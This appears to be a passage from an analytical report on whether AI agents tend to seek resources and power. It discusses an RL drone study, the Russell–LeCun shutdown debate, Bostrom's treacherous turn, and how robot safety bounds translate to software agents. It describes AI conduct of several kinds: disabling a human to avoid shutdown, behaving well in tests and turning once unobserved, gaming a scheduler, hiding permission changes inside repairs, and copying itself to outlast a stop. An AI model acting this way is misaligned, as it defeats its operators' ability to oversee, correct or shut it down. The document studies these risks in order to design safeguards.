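LeCun and Zador could reply that Floreano and Mondada used artificial evolution, which is the kind of process that produces a survival instinct. That reply doesn't apply to the simulated drone in *Learning to Recharge* (Theile, Bayerlein and colleagues, 2023), which was trained by reinforcement learning. The drone had to photograph every target area on a map. It received a reward of 0.01 for each new square it covered and lost 0.02 for each step, with no reward for charging. It still learned when to land and recharge, and on familiar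 maps it needed about 17 per cent fewer steps than a drone following a simple rule written by the team.

However, before each move, the software removed any action that would leave the drone with too little charge to reach a landing zone. Theile and colleagues also trained three drones without any such restrictions, and none learned to recharge. Two never took off, and the third covered what it could on one charge and didn't come back.

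A drone could even do better by crashing. In these tests, a crash carried a penalty of 5 and ended the flight. With a discount factor of 0.99, an endless series of step penalties adds up to 0.02 ÷ 0.01 = 2, so crashing is worse than flying around uselessly. With a discount factor of 0.999, the total is 20, so crashing is better for a drone that hasn't yet learned to finish its task. Theile and colleagues saw this happen when they raised the discount factor during training. Here a higher discount factor gave the drone a reason to destroy itself, whereas in the earlier models it gave the robot more reason to recharge.

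These experiments are good evidence that an agent can come to seek energy without an instinct or reward for doing so. They are much weaker evidence that agents will exceed their limits, because critics of the thesis would also expect a robot to recharge when its task needs energy and a charger is nearby.

The drone could not have exceeded its limits. It had seven actions: four directions of flight, taking off, landing and charging. Its battery held at most 100 steps of flight, and it could charge only in landing zones marked on its map. It had no model of an operator who might switch it off, so it could not identify the operator as an obstacle. Its behaviour was therefore almost certain to be bounded whether the thesis is true or false. The likelihood ratio is about 1, so the behaviour is almost no evidence either way.

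### Russell's replies to LeCun

LeCun and Zador's article led to a public online debate in which Stuart Russell defended the thesis with a version of the coffee example. In it, a person has some chance, however small, of switching the robot off, and the robot has a button that switches off the person. The robot is rewarded only for fetching coffee, so its best plan includes pressing the button.

Zador objected that attacking people is risky, since they may retaliate or build other robots for protection. Russell replied that this changes the problem, and that pressing the button is optimal in the problem as stated. Both are right. Suppose the coffee is ten steps away, the discount factor is 0.99, and pressing the button takes one extra step during which nobody can switch the robot off. The delay reduces the reward by 1 per cent, so the robot should press the button only if the chance of a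 shutdown is above about 0.1 per cent per step. Any risk of retaliation would raise that threshold. The phrase "however small" is correct only if pressing the button has no downside.

LeCun's main answer was that designers would include safeguards in the objective, just as they put brakes in cars, and would change the objective if something went wrong. Facebook, where LeCun worked, had stopped maximising clicks for this reason. Russell thought the example weakened LeCun's case, because Facebook had put the wrong objective into a system that reached billions of people and noticed only after the system was in use. LeCun found this unremarkable, because societies correct bad incentives all the time.

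The two agreed that designers make mistakes but disagreed about whether people would correct them in time. Yoshua Bengio, another AI researcher in the debate, worried that more powerful systems would be better at exploiting mistakes and would leave less time to react. The robots in this report fit LeCun's view that people would correct mistakes in time, because the robots' mistakes have been local and their operators could still change the software afterwards.

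LeCun also said that essentially no AI system at the time was autonomous, because developers trained systems in advance and the systems then carried out their tasks without regard to the objective. That described most AI in 2019 fairly well, but it doesn't fit the language models in the last section, which form new plans while they work and have sometimes used those plans to get around restrictions.

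In *Review of Debate on Instrumental Convergence*, Alex Turner (writing as TurnTrout), who worked on the theorem about power-seeking, considered the whole exchange confused. He argues that the participants should have debated how probable it is, given an environment and a view of which objectives are likely, that seeking power is the best policy or that an agent learns to seek it. Examples of single robots, real or imaginary, can't settle a question about probability unless it is clear how people chose them.

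### Robots that never reached the market

The robots people can observe are a biased sample of the robots that engineers could build. Nobody would buy a vacuum cleaner that stopped cleaning to search for sockets or a truck that stayed at its charger instead of working. Most designs that behaved this way would fail during development, and few would appear in any public record.

Suppose engineers try 1,000 designs, and testing removes 95 per cent of those that overreach. If overreaching is common, affecting 100 designs, five of them get through, and 99.4 per cent of the products on sale behave well. If it is rare, affecting ten designs, 99.95 per cent do. Seeing one well-behaved product therefore lowers the odds that overreaching is common by only about 0.5 per cent. Seeing one well-behaved prototype, picked before testing, lowers them by 9 per cent. Records of abandoned prototypes would be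 much better evidence than the products on sale, but companies rarely publish them.

This filter weakens the record as evidence about what agents tend to do, but it also improves safety. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor describe this safety benefit in *AI as Normal Technology*, an April 2025 essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. In their example, if a robot sent to buy paperclips as quickly as possible broke traffic laws or stole the paperclips, its owners would shut it down and redesign it. They argue that a system has to perform well in minor jobs before anyone trusts it with important ones.

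Narayanan and Kapoor cite self-driving cars as a case where safety and commercial success went together. Waymo was cautious and did well, while Uber sold its self-driving unit and Cruise lost its licence and was due to close. They think safety partly explains these outcomes. They contrast this with social media companies, which arguably paid too little attention to the harm their recommendation systems might do, partly because it is hard to trace a social problem to one product.

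Resource-seeking could be easy or hard to notice. A robot parked at someone else's charger is easy to see, and the robot's owner is easy to find. An agent that uses slightly more computing time than it needs, across thousands of accounts, might look like ordinary growth in demand, and a company that sells computing time would have little reason to complain.

Selection can also favour the behaviour that worries people. Buyers want vacuum cleaners that clean and return to the dock, but they choose trading software for how much money it makes. This complicates LeCun and Zador's claim that AI has escaped natural selection. According to *The Selfish Machine*, optimists base their view that machines won't share human vices on this claim. Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026) reports that the biologists Eörs Szathmáry and Viktor Müller and the AI researcher Luc Steels warn that AI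 able to evolve might pose risks long before it reached human-level intelligence.

### When good behaviour stops being informative

In *Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines*, an excerpt from a 2014 book, Bostrom imagines that cars, household robots and military drones become safer over the years as they become smarter. People conclude from this record that smarter AI is safer. Then a much more capable system behaves well in every test because it understands that good behavior will get it released, and it turns on people once they can't stop it. Bostrom calls this the "treacherous turn".

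Such an agent makes good behaviour in tests almost as likely when the thesis is true as when it is false. In the earlier illustration, the agent with the bank account had a 0.5 chance of staying within its limits if the thesis was true. If an agent that would overreach hides this in 80 per cent of tests, the chance of good behaviour rises to 0.9, compared with 0.95 if the thesis is false. A good test result then lowers the odds that the thesis is true by about 5 per cent, instead of by nearly half.

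The legal scholar John Danaher, in *Why AI Doomsayers are like Sceptical Theists and Why it Matters* (2015), compares Bostrom with religious thinkers who answer the problem of evil by saying that humans can't know God's reasons. They hold that no amount of seemingly pointless suffering counts against God. Danaher argues that if, similarly, no amount of good behaviour counts in favour of an AI system, people lose their usual way of finding out whether a machine is safe. He thinks this could either reduce Bostrom's position to absurdity or give people another reason to share Bostrom's fear.

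Bostrom's argument applies only to agents that can recognise a test and plan around it, so it is no reason to distrust a robot vacuum. It has some force for language models, since Gemini 2.5 Pro's recorded thoughts sometimes included the possibility that a shutdown message was part of the challenge. Narayanan and Kapoor treat deception as an engineering problem and point out that developers can examine a system's internals as well as its behaviour in tests, an advantage over an opponent who can only watch what it does. Whether that advantage is large enough depends on how well people can interpret the internals.

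### Five bounds and their software counterparts

The record of robots is more useful as a guide to methods. The five main bounds on robots all have counterparts for software agents.

| Bound on a robot | Counterpart for a software agent |
|---|---|
| The battery has a fixed capacity | A quota on storage or computing time, or a spending limit |
| The robot uses only listed chargers | A list of permitted websites, tools and accounts |
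| Fleet control allocates chargers | A scheduler or a manager allocates computing time and money |
| People hold the tools and spare parts | People approve changes to code and permissions |
| An emergency stop cuts the motors' power | An operator ends the program and cancels its access |

**Fixed capacity** applies least well to general agents. A full battery makes more charging useless, so the robot has no reason to stay at the charger. A quota stops an agent from taking more but doesn't make more any less useful, and money has no natural upper limit. Toda's fungus-eater with an unlimited stomach, which keeps eating and never mines, is a closer comparison than a docking robot. A capable agent could also open more accounts, whereas a warehouse robot can't give itself a second battery compartment. If each account allows 100 hours of computing and the agent opens ten, it has 1,000 hours without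 exceeding the quota on any of them.

**Listed sources** carry over well to general agents, because a firewall can block every address that isn't on a list. Security engineers follow the principle of least privilege, giving a program only the access it needs for its job. A docking robot meets this standard with almost no extra work, since its charger only charges. An agent's permitted tools are more flexible. An agent that may only send email could ask a person for a password, and one that can edit its own settings could add to the list. Nobody can list everything an agent might do with email, whereas Theile and colleagues could list all of their drone's actions in seven words.

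Outside allocation is common in computing, where schedulers divide processors among programs. It works well when the scheduler can measure what each program needs, and less well when it has to rely on what the program requests. Suppose a scheduler divides 100 processors between two agents in proportion to their requests. If each requests 50, each gets 50, but if one requests 150 instead, it gets 75 and the other gets 25. Open-RMF's robots have no reason to exaggerate, but an agent that understood the rule could work out that exaggerating would get it more processors. The scheduler could prevent this by charging for each processor or by checking how much the agent uses.

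**Human-held repair**, the bound Pinker had in mind with the screwdriver, is strong for a robot that can't open its own casing. Humanoids that change their own batteries have begun to weaken it. Software agents weaken it further, because operators may ask an agent that writes code to fix the system itself. The operators can require a person to approve every change and keep the approval keys where the agent can't reach them. But the agent could propose a genuine repair that also widened its permissions, and the reviewer would have to notice. A technician fitting a new wheel doesn't have to check for hidden changes like this, because the wheel is the same whoever asked for it.

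An **independent stop** carries over well to general agents that run in one place. The operating system can end a program without its cooperation, much as the relay cuts a robot's motors, and switching off the computer works even if the operating system fails. LeCun similarly argued to Russell that even a very intelligent machine has physical needs that leave it open to attack. In Pinker's 2018 article, the computer scientist Ramez Naam says that an AI that designed a faster chip would still need a factory, energy and materials to make it.

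These physical limits restrict an agent that has to build its own hardware more than one that can rent it. With a bank account and internet access, an agent could start copies of itself in several data centres or hand part of its job to another company's agent. Ending the original program would leave the rest running, whereas a stopped truck has no copy working in another warehouse. To make a software stop as dependable as the red button, an operator would need a complete record of every computer and account the agent had used, stored where the agent could not reach it, and the authority to shut them all off.
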